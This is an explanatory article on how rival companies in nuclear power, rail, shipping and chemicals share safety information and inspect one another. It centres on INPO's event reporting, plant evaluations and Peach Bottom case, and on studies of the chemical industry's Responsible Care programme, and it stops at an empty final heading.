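# Industry peer-sharing institutions in nuclear power, rail and maritime safety

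## Why rival companies share their mistakes, and two ways of doing it

Several hazardous industries, including nuclear power, railways and merchant shipping, have institutions through which competing companies tell one another about accidents, faults and errors. Most of the exchange is confidential, and it runs alongside government regulation. The best known of these institutions is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

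An operator is the company that runs a plant, railway or ship and is responsible for its safety. A peer-sharing body is an organisation, run by or for operators, through which they exchange safety information and sometimes inspect one another. Much of that information concerns near misses (American railways say "close calls"), which are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a train passing a red signal on an empty line. Serious accidents are rare, so a single operator has few of its own to learn from. Near misses are more common, and an industry that pools them has many more cases to study than any one company does.

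Self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces standards for its own members, differs from sharing information. A body that only circulates accounts of mishaps is not regulating its members, but it starts to do so when it inspects them, grades them and presses the weak ones to improve.

### Clubs of companies and schemes for workers

Peer-sharing takes two main forms. One is a club of companies. Each member reports its own events, receives the other members' reports, and opens its sites to inspections, known as peer reviews, by teams that include staff from other operators. The findings stay mostly within the membership.

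In a reporting scheme, individual workers write to a neutral receiver outside their employer's chain of command. The reports are confidential, which means the receiver hides the worker's identity from the employer and the public. The receiver does know who wrote, and so can call back with questions, which is impossible with an anonymous report. The receiver then passes the substance to the company or publishes it for the whole industry.

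Five bodies stand for the two forms:

- INPO, a club, inspects American nuclear plants and circulates lessons from their faults among the companies that run them.
- The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a club that nuclear companies formed after the Chernobyl disaster, does similar work across national borders.
- The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) takes reports from American railway workers, with the space agency NASA as the neutral receiver.
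- CIRAS, a British charity, takes confidential reports from railway staff and other transport workers.
- CHIRP, also a British charity, takes them from seafarers and from people who work in aviation.

A club has to overcome companies' reluctance to expose themselves to rivals, while a reporting scheme has to overcome employees' reluctance to expose themselves to their managers, which can be considerable. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described a survey of the rig's crew from a few weeks before the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Some 46 percent of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. An exchange among head offices will not reveal what a crew never tells its own managers. But a club of chief executives may have a good deal of influence over a shipowner who would ignore a charity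 that receives letters from deckhands.

### Shared fate

A company that tells others about a mistake reveals a weakness to competitors, and perhaps to lawyers and journalists, while most of the benefit goes to other companies. The usual explanation of why nuclear operators do it anyway is shared fate, meaning that one operator's accident brings heavy losses on all the others. INPO's founding chairman described how the industry realized this after Three Mile Island, concluding, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees traced the change in American nuclear safety since the accident in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO, and judged self-regulation a surprising success.

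Rees calls the arrangement communitarian regulation, a middle way between state control and leaving firms alone. One part is an industrial morality, a shared and fairly detailed understanding of how a responsible operator behaves. The other is communal pressure, in which members of the industry hold one another to that understanding, so a company with a bad plant has to face its peers as well as the government. Rees argued that where both are strong, responsibility becomes part of how companies are organised and no longer depends on the conscience of particular managers.

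One company's mistakes can hurt its rivals in more than one way. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes a "reputation commons", a shared good name that any one firm can damage for all, which arises because outsiders often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. Governments may also find it easier to treat an industry as a single group. When the US government could not determine which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. Investors behave similarly. Shares in electric utilities generally lost value after the Three Mile Island accident, including those of companies with no connection to the plant.

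None of this ensures that companies act safely. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose thirty companies run similar plants, and an accident costs the company that has it $5 billion and each of the other twenty-nine $1 billion. A safety measure costs one company $10 million a year and cuts its yearly probability of an accident by 0.001. That company's expected gain is 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million a year, and the other companies' combined expected gain is 0.001 × $29 billion, or $29 million a year.

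| Invented example | Expected yearly gain | Yearly cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that takes the measure | $5m | $10m | −$5m |
| The other 29 companies together | $29m | nothing | +$29m |
| All 30 companies | $34m | $10m | +$24m |

The owner declines, though the other companies would prefer that it took the measure. If all thirty companies took it, each would pay $10 million and gain $34 million. But any single company would do even better by holding back while the others went ahead, since it would save $10 million and lose only $5 million. Each company therefore wants a rule that binds its competitors but not itself, which is known as the free-rider problem.

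So shared fate gives companies a motive to police one another, but does not make any of them comply. Even the motive to police is weak when each company acts alone. A company that brings one laggard into line gains $1 million a year, so it would not spend more than that to do it. Together the twenty-nine could spend up to $29 million a year, which is a reason to set up a common inspectorate with a shared budget. The inspectorate then needs a penalty or reward worth more than $5 million a year to the laggard. It might be the threat of a regulator's attention, a higher insurance premium, or humiliation in front of other chief executives. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of the chemical industry, describes this approach with the classic phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on".

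Two changes to the numbers make the problem easier. If one owner held ten of the thirty businesses, the measure at any one of them would save it $14 million (0.001 × $5 billion, plus nine times 0.001 × $1 billion), so it would pay the $10 million without anyone's encouragement. Concentrated industries can therefore manage with less enforcement than scattered ones. And if an accident cost its owner $12 billion instead of $5 billion, the measure would pay for itself, and a company would adopt it once it heard of it. Much of the advice nuclear operators share is probably of this kind. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a very simple scram, a rapid emergency shutdown of a reactor, costs roughly $10 million, so advice that prevents one needs no enforcement.

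Companies can free-ride by not becoming members. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine firms in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and INPO was in talks with many other newcomers. A company that stays outside still benefits from the public confidence that the members' safety record has earned, and it could also destroy that confidence.

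### A test: Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry is an unusually good case for studying whether communal pressure is enough without penalties. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls suggested that only people who lived close to a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Rees (1997), in *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry*, treated it as the leading environmental example of regulation by an industry association.

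Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices between them. The codes set out what companies had to organise, but not the results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to have a programme for the continuing reduction of waste, but chose its own targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but during the 1990s it never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

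*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with non-members. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of firms in the programme rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They then estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

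The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not. This fits the theory of shared fate, since these firms had the most to lose from a bad reputation. They also polluted more for their size and branch of the industry. On the main estimate, after joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but almost all of the acceleration came from companies outside the programme.

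The negative effect is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, although that method draws only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The study supports fairly well the weaker claim that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress on pollution. King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism, since poor performers could join for the respectability and nobody checked whether they then did what membership required.

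However, a frightened industry might want more than a fall in pollution. Barnett and King measured shared fate directly, from changes in other chemical firms' share prices in the five days after an accident. They studied 735 firms and 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000, all of which killed or injured someone. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other companies with operations in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average fall was about 1.1 percent. After Responsible Care began, it was negligible.

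The reduction came mainly from accidents at member companies, which hurt other companies' shares less than before. Barnett and King think better communication is the likely cause, since members had opened their plants to visitors, worked with local officials and organised a quick response when something went wrong. They also checked whether memories of Bhopal had simply faded, and found no clear sign that they had.

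Together, the two studies cast doubt on the idea that shared fate leads to safety. Responsible Care seems to have weakened the tie between companies without making its members any cleaner, a possibility King and Lenox had raised. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish whatever the public thinks of them, but a chemical company suffers from a poor reputation, which its trade association can try to improve without cutting emissions. The association's other duties may also conflict with improving safety. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the American Petroleum Institute could not be a reliable source of drilling standards while it was also the oil industry's chief lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

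The main evidence in favour of Responsible Care concerns accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. If that is right, the programme had a large benefit that emissions data would not show.

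The benefit appears only after a correction for the kind of firm that chose to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that in the raw data member plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 a year per hundred plants against 1.12. To make the correction, they used the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required firms with a high share to cut those pollutants, so joining cost them little extra, and they joined more often. The method works if that share is unrelated to accidents except through its effect on joining. They argued that it is, because the equipment that cleans exhaust air is different from the guards and pressure controls that protect workers, and different agencies regulate the two.

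Even so, the result implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per hundred without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. That is a large difference to infer from one statistical correction, and the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per hundred plants. This smaller effect is easier to believe and would still be worth having, as they value it at $180 million a year.

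Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a reasonable explanation for why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents often depends on management attention, which is fairly cheap, and having fewer accidents reduces a company's liability and insurance costs. Workers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting emissions tends to require new equipment, and the company gets little in return if the law does not restrict the substance. In terms of the invented example, some accident prevention already pays for itself, and chief executives who have to report to their peers may simply notice this sooner. Pollution control is closer to the $10 million measure that returns $5 million.

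King and Lenox knew that INPO was a counterexample to their pessimism, and drew on Rees to explain it. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation had reduced the competition between them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish a company that defied its peers. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs informed outsiders to impose the penalties, whether a state agency, an independent certifier or the press.

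The chemical industry later tried part of this remedy. From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But certification does not itself penalise a company. If a certifier finds that a company has skipped the $10 million measure, the finding changes nothing until someone makes skipping it cost more than $5 million.

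## INPO: how American nuclear operators inform and inspect one another

Unlike Responsible Care in its first decade, INPO sends teams to inspect its members and puts increasing pressure on any member that ignores their findings. It also runs the system through which every American nuclear plant learns about faults at the others. The electricity companies set up that system after an accident that a reactor manufacturer's engineers had foreseen.

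### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island used water under high pressure to carry heat away from its fuel. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve opened, and it was supposed to close once the pressure dropped. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, after other equipment had failed, the valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone to close the valve, not whether it had closed, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor suffered severe damage.

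The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, expected the radiation to have a negligible effect on people's physical health. It estimated the accident's direct cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, even if the company could restart the reactor. It agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not consider crew error the fundamental cause, because the crew had been poorly trained, their written procedures were confusing, and nobody had passed on the lessons of earlier incidents.

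The most important of those incidents took place on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, describes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* an event that began almost exactly like the later accident, with a loss of water to the steam generator and a relief valve that stayed open. The crew also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because a rising water level misled them. However, as the President's Commission noted, the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and the crew blocked off the valve after about 20 minutes. The event had no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated, but neither told other plants what a crew should do in that situation.

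Some people inside Babcock & Wilcox saw the danger. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, an engineer named Joe Kelly suggested in November 1977 that the firm warn its customers, but the training department turned him down. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the firm's head of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo. The firm still issued no new instructions, and the President's Commission found that this warning, which could have prevented the accident, "fell between the cracks." An engineer at another power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, raised a similar concern that April. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its other customers about the concern or about the nine times relief valves had stuck open at its plants.

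Even a clear warning might have got lost at Three Mile Island. The analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions on how to choose among them. A summary could take several months to reach the right person, and the member of the training department who reviewed the summaries often did not get to them for several more months. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

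The commission concluded that the industry had come to equate regulatory compliance with safety. It wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" and to arrange independent evaluations of its plants. It also called for the systematic study of operating experience, the industry's term for recorded events and faults and the lessons drawn from them. An international network would carry the findings quickly to the plants that needed them, and companies would make any necessary changes by a realistic deadline. The commission suggested that INPO, which the industry had just created, might do this work.

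The companies had begun to respond before the commission reported. In *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, an address from late 1979, Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, describes how eight senior executives formed an oversight committee in April. A second industry committee recommended an institute for plant operations. Selby expected membership to be voluntary but required for new insurance, which would give companies a good reason to join.

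INPO's leaders described their progress to the regulator in March 1980, and the transcript is available as the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). INPO then had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from its members, and a budget of $11 million. Two teams were running trial evaluations. INPO's president was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine Nautilus. In 1986 his successor, Zack Pate, reported that INPO had more than 400 staff and had completed 231 plant evaluations (Pate, in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*).

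### Who controls INPO

The companies that INPO inspects also control it. Its board consists of chief executives from member companies and INPO's own chief executive, whom the board elects. The board approves the annual dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each member has. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member continuously.

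In its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), INPO reported 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff. In its own *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it had reported 27 members, a budget of $81.6 million and about 360 staff.

INPO's board is made up of utility executives, who might tell it to go easy on utilities, but there are some safeguards. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the nuclear industry reviews INPO's work. INPO writes its standards with help from its members but makes no allowance for one company's difficulties, such as an agreement with a union. It also does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power, so it avoids the double role that the Deepwater Horizon commission criticised in the American Petroleum Institute. The directors' own interests are probably a stronger protection.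 Because an accident at one company's plant would hurt them all, each director has a reason to want strict inspections of the others, and none can easily ask for an exemption.

Members supply people as well as money. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected another 650 people to join it for short assignments in 2025, including plant visits. Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that INPO would get people with recent experience of running a plant, and that their employers would get them back after they had seen good and bad practice at many other plants.

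### How a fault at one plant becomes a task for the rest

INPO gave an example of this exchange in 2007. Staff at one plant found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which supplies backup power to safety equipment. The damage could have disabled the generator. Safety systems at many plants have similar components, and other companies used the information to inspect their own generators before they failed.

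Under the procedures in the 2026 NRC report, a fault of this kind would go through six steps:

1. The plant enters the event in the Industry Reporting and Information System, a database that members share. For the most urgent events it has six business days from discovery to file a preliminary record. For others it has about a month to file a preliminary record, or 90 days to file a complete one.
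2. INPO's staff screen the record and tag it by subject so that they can find related events.
3. Analysts judge how significant the event is, and whether it could happen elsewhere or forms part of a trend.
4. If the lesson applies widely, INPO sends every plant an event report, graded from Level 1 to Level 4.
5. Each plant assesses the report. If it contains recommendations, the plant must evaluate them and take appropriate action.
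6. The next team to inspect the plant checks whether the action was effective.

| Event report | Content | What a plant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Recommended actions after significant events, or on a critical issue or worsening trend | Comply |
| Level 2 | Recommendations on a broader concern that affects safety or reliability | Comply |
| Level 3 | Notice of important events and their lessons, without recommendations | Review, and act where appropriate |
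| Level 4 | Analysis of notable trends, without recommendations | Review, and act where appropriate |

INPO does more than circulate information, because its inspectors also check how plants have responded to recommendations. In one case from INPO's 2007 report, a team reviewing a plant's response to earlier recommendations found a problem with a transformer, which would probably have failed catastrophically if the plant had not dealt with it in time. A plant that had filed the recommendations without acting on them, as Three Mile Island might have done in 1979, would have missed the problem.

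Pooling also helps identify faults that look like bad luck at any one plant. By 2007, American plants were filing more than 2,000 entries a year, or about 30 to 40 per plant. When the number of scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, INPO's analysts traced much of the increase to equipment in four systems, including the feedwater system, the turbine generator and the main transformer. Individual plants could not carry out some of the remedies alone, so INPO involved the companies' head offices and their suppliers.

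The same process would have given the 1977 event at Davis-Besse a much better chance of reaching Three Mile Island. Eighteen months passed between the two events, while plants in 2007 typically reported an event in less than 50 days. The report would also have gone directly to every operator, without relying on the manufacturer to tell its customers. But the Davis-Besse event did no serious harm, so somebody at INPO would still have had to recognise that the same mistake at full power could wreck a reactor. If the analysts had given it a low grade, plants would have received a notice with no recommendations. In a 2002 case at Davis-Besse, the company did receive a warning but made poor use of it.

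INPO also limits what members share and how they use it. Details of a particular plant's evaluation stay private, as do records of individual employees and information about electricity markets. Members may not use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage, and they try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. These rules address reasons a company might have for withholding information. INPO's policy is to give all its event reports to WANO, but it has had to cut back in recent years as American export controls have become more complex.

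### A plant evaluation

A nuclear plant receives an evaluation about every two years, alternately a peer review and a smaller "continuum site visit". The peer review follows the rules of WANO, whose Atlanta centre INPO runs, and takes a team of about 18 to 25 people, some from INPO and some from other operators. The site visit has a basic team of four, but INPO adds more people if the plant's performance raises concerns.

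The evaluators compare the plant with INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which cover 15 areas. Some are technical, such as maintenance, chemistry and fire protection, while others concern the whole organisation, such as how well managers lead and how it learns from mistakes. Before the main visit, team members study the plant's data, and some watch work there, usually during a maintenance shutdown or another busy time. The team also puts control-room crews through simulated emergencies and, where possible, observes the plant starting up, refuelling or holding a fire drill.

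INPO aims for a higher standard than the law requires, so a plant that breaks no rules can still do badly in an INPO evaluation. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

In the evaluations that INPO described in 2007, the team wrote up each weakness as an "area for improvement". The company replied with specific corrective actions, and INPO included the reply in its final report. Later teams checked whether the actions had worked. The process resembles the handling of an event report, except that the plant learns from its own faults.

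An evaluation ends with an exit meeting, where the team presents its findings to the company's chief executive. The chief executive also receives a rating for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). Some of what the team reports is intuition, such as a sense that a problem is developing although the plant's results are still good. Telling the chief executive in person makes it harder for lower-level managers to soften the news, and the chief executive has the authority to spend money or replace people.

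INPO said in 2007 that plants rated 1 or 2 tended to have strong, self-critical leaders and exceptionally reliable equipment. Plants rated 3 or 4 might have low standards, weak day-to-day operation and staff who lacked some of the basic knowledge for their jobs. No plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

INPO raises the standard behind its ratings over time. In 2007 it noted that the number of plants in the top two categories had stayed fairly constant while its expectations had risen substantially. A plant that maintains its performance may therefore receive a lower rating. The rising standard also makes the ratings a poor guide to whether the industry as a whole has become safer, even for the few people allowed to see them.

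### From a poor rating to suspension

INPO's rating system grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives. INPO prepared a set of indicators for every plant, including a judgement of its overall performance, and gave them to each chief executive. The board then decided that INPO should make such an assessment after every evaluation and share it privately at the exit meeting. INPO added the numerical rating later. It said that managers wanted to know more precisely how they measured up, and that it had a duty to its members to identify weak plants and push them to improve.

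INPO describes only in outline how chief executives use one another's ratings. It treats the details of each plant's evaluation as private, but it says its evaluations prompt "peer-to-peer accountability", and it has brought companies that did not comply before its board. The head of a company with a poor plant would probably be uncomfortable explaining it to the executives on that board, especially if the same people meet every year at INPO's conference for chief executives.

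INPO first responds to a weak plant mostly by helping it. It watches the plant more closely and may offer an assistance visit, for which it tries to find someone from another company who is particularly good at the relevant job. It made 289 such visits in 2006. If the plant keeps performing badly, or declines sharply, INPO can place it in its Special Focus category and require measures to restore its performance. In 2007 a special board, normally made up of executives from INPO and the industry, reviewed the progress of each plant in this category.

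INPO takes stronger measures only when a company does not respond or its problems persist. INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and, if that fails, the company's board. The company may also have to appear before INPO's own board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to do this, but it expected that suspension would seriously affect a company's ability to keep operating, partly because insurance would be harder to get. A poor evaluation alone can raise a member's insurance costs.

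The threat of losing insurance does much to solve the problem in the example of the thirty companies, in which a laggard needed a penalty of more than $5 million a year, because losing insurance could cost a company far more than that. But suspension would also leave the other members with less influence over the plant that worried them most, and less information about it. The members therefore have good reason to avoid suspending a company, and a stubborn company may guess this. In practice, the steps before suspension matter more, and their effect depends on whether a company's leaders care what their peers and directors think.

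### Peach Bottom: when private pressure was not enough

The clearest public record of INPO using its stronger measures concerns Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. According to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, an INPO study in December 1985 found that the company's performance was continuing to decline. The following month Pate wrote to the company's chairman, John Everett, that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low."

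The regulator, the NRC, was also concerned about what it saw as a pattern of inattention, failure to follow procedures and general complacency. In June 1986 it proposed a $200,000 penalty for violations resulting from numerous errors by control-room staff. One of its senior officials wrote to the chairman about the pattern.

Neither letter fixed the problem. In March 1987, fifteen months after INPO's study, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC's chairman later said the reasons were "pervasive inattentiveness" among the control room staff on watch and management's failure to correct it.

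INPO then bypassed the company's managers. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to a special committee of the company's board of directors, setting out the history of INPO's evaluations and making recommendations. INPO also asked for the letter to be made public, which was striking because the organisation depends on confidentiality. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, writing in the covering note that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). This was true in the sense that INPO had been complaining about the plant for at least two years.

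Austin resigned five days later. According to TMIA, the resignation followed the publication of INPO's criticism, which called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation."

INPO's share of the credit is hard to judge. By then the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million, and the governor of Pennsylvania had asked the NRC to hold public hearings on its management. The letter may have persuaded the directors that the trouble lay with top management, which a fine or a shutdown order does not by itself establish. But as long as INPO's criticism stayed private, the plant kept running and its problems continued. The case fits King and Lenox's view that self-regulation works when informed outsiders are ready to impose penalties.

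Peach Bottom is also unrepresentative because it became public. If a chief executive hears bad news at an exit meeting and quickly fixes the plant's problems, the record stays confidential. INPO's private pressure may have worked many times without leaving evidence outsiders could examine. The case shows only that a determined or complacent management could resist that pressure for a long time.

### Lighter monitoring for most plants

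A plant can deteriorate considerably in the two years between evaluations. In the second half of 2014, INPO began to monitor performance continuously. Each staff member assigned to this work follows about six plants, using monthly data, event reports and conversations with managers. These staff review performance together twice a quarter, and INPO's senior leaders look at selected plants several times a month. INPO gives each plant's leaders a summary of how it views their plant.

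INPO places each plant in one of four categories according to its current performance and how likely it is to sustain it:

- "Monitoring" is for plants with exemplary performance that find and correct their own weaknesses. INPO's contact with them is routine.
- "Augmented Monitoring" is for plants that are mostly strong but have some gaps. They need a detailed improvement plan, and INPO gives them targeted help if progress is too slow.
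- "Full Monitoring" is for plants with wider or deeper problems, which generally cannot recover without help from INPO and the industry.
- "Special Focus" is a subset of Full Monitoring for particular cases of concern.

Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, said in an interview that just under 70 percent of plants were in the lightest category in January 2026 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). INPO wants to raise the share to 90 percent by 2030. Place was speaking of all the plants INPO is responsible for, including some in Canada, China and other countries.

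It makes sense for INPO to concentrate on the weaker plants, because its staff is limited and a large inspection takes up a strong plant's time for little benefit. But INPO decides which category a plant belongs in and has now set itself a target for how many should be in the best one, which could tempt it to be generous. Strong plants also see fewer large teams. In 2007, 15 to 20 people evaluated them about every two years, and now every other visit may involve only a handful. How well this works depends largely on whether the data would reveal a plant that was becoming complacent, which was the problem at Peach Bottom. INPO also watches crews at work, which suggests that it does not rely on the data alone.

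### The start-ups that have not joined

INPO's complete coverage of American nuclear plants may not last, because most of the nine companies in the US Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors had not joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. The department aimed to have the reactors sustaining nuclear reactions by 4 July 2026. When Camacho contacted all nine companies, only Natura Resources had joined. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy indicated that they might join INPO's programmes. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without answering the question, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

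The supplier programme is a much smaller commitment than full membership. It lets manufacturers and other contractors exchange experience with plant operators. INPO developed its evaluations and ratings for the operators, which in the past were nearly always electricity companies that bought their reactors from someone else. Many of the start-ups plan to own and run the reactors they design, so they would eventually be candidates for full membership, including the evaluations and ratings.

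Aalo gave the fullest explanation for waiting. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that INPO's model would need careful adaptation to smaller reactors. The company also wanted to know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors before committing to a second set of expectations, and it would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. The argument is reasonable for a company that has yet to generate any electricity, but it is less convincing as a reason to avoid talking to INPO, which is still deciding how to treat small reactors and has set up a committee to hear what newcomers need.

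Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that these businesses will question anything that does not contribute directly to their profits. Established operators have seen that INPO's advice can prevent expensive shutdowns, but a start-up has not and may see it only as more bureaucracy.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. The established operators mostly run similar types of reactor that they did not design, so they lose little by discussing a faulty pump. A start-up's design may be its main asset, and its rivals are competing for the same investors. Place acknowledged to Gallier that newcomers want to protect their intellectual property, and INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to them. By April it had signed agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. Place said that these companies and the 11 reactor vendors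 already in the supplier programme made up most of the leading companies in the new market.

INPO's main reply to the doubters is that a serious event at even a small experimental reactor would create difficulties for every nuclear plant, whether or not its operator belongs to INPO. Place also argues that much of INPO's knowledge applies to new reactors, because people will still make mistakes there and the equipment that turns heat into electricity is often familiar. INPO has already worked with a gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay in China, which differs greatly from the water-cooled reactors at American plants.

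The argument from shared fate is probably more persuasive to the established companies than to the start-ups. A utility with several profitable reactors has more to lose from someone else's accident than a company with one unfinished design, which may run out of money long before an accident happens anywhere. INPO also has little power over a company that has not joined, since its strongest penalty is to suspend a membership. It has not decided what to do about the pilot reactors, which operate under the Energy Department's authority. Place said that INPO had not been deeply involved with the department's reactors in the past and would talk to the owners again when their projects became commercial. The owners will need insurance by then, and insurers already refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

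## How INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission divide the work

Two organizations inspect American nuclear companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, licenses plants, sets binding rules, inspects against them and punishes violations. It can also order a plant to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom. INPO has no legal powers and judges plants against its own, higher standard. Aalo was reluctant to answer to both before it knew what the Commission would require.

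INPO and the NRC both examine the same control rooms and pumps. An NRC inspector generally has to tie a criticism to a federal requirement, but an INPO team does not. INPO also evaluates each company's head office every six years. Place told Gallier that the NRC does not typically look at corporate performance.

US tax law classifies INPO as a charity that "relieves the burden of Government." But INPO has tried from the start not to become, or appear to be, an arm of the government or its adviser. Plant staff would probably say less to INPO's evaluators if they mistook them for federal inspectors.

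### What INPO passes on

A memorandum of agreement governs how INPO and the NRC deal with each other. The current version dates from December 2022, according to the NRC's notice of their 2026 annual meeting. An earlier version, the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), sets out the terms in detail, and INPO's January 2025 account describes the same main arrangements. The 2007 agreement was not legally binding, and the NRC could depart from it whenever it thought its duties required it to.

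Under the 2007 terms, the NRC's access depended on the kind of information:

| INPO's information | What the NRC receives | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly data on each plant's operation and shutdowns | Quarterly data, with no restrictions on use | Whatever the NRC publishes |
| Radiation exposure at each plant, and industry-wide performance results | Data that it may publish | Whatever the NRC publishes |
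| Other performance data on particular plants | Data on request | Nothing, unless the law compels disclosure |
| Final event reports | Copies for its staff | Nothing |
| Plant evaluation and accreditation reports | Permission to read them at the plant or at INPO's offices in Atlanta | Nothing |

The NRC can read the most sensitive documents, the plant evaluations, but does not normally keep them. This makes them harder for outsiders to obtain, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds. The industry's mutual insurer has better access. In a statement included in the NRC's 2026 report, INPO says its members have told it to make copies of their evaluations available to the insurer.

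NRC staff see a good deal of INPO information that is not public, but INPO receives little such information in return. The NRC generally cannot give INPO anything that it withholds from the public.

NRC staff can also accompany an INPO team if the plant agrees. Under the 2007 agreement, the two organizations expected this to happen several times a year, but the NRC's regional staff would not normally observe an evaluation in their own region. This restriction presumably reassures plant workers that a frank remark to an INPO evaluator will not reach the NRC official who inspects their plant.

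The NRC's agreement with INPO limited how far the regulator could rely on INPO. If a fault might affect many plants, the NRC could consider that INPO had already sent out a report, but could not use that as its only reason for not issuing its own notice. This matters to outsiders because the NRC publishes its notices. The NRC also had to check INPO's figures for a particular plant with the company before basing a regulatory decision on them.

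### When INPO finds a violation

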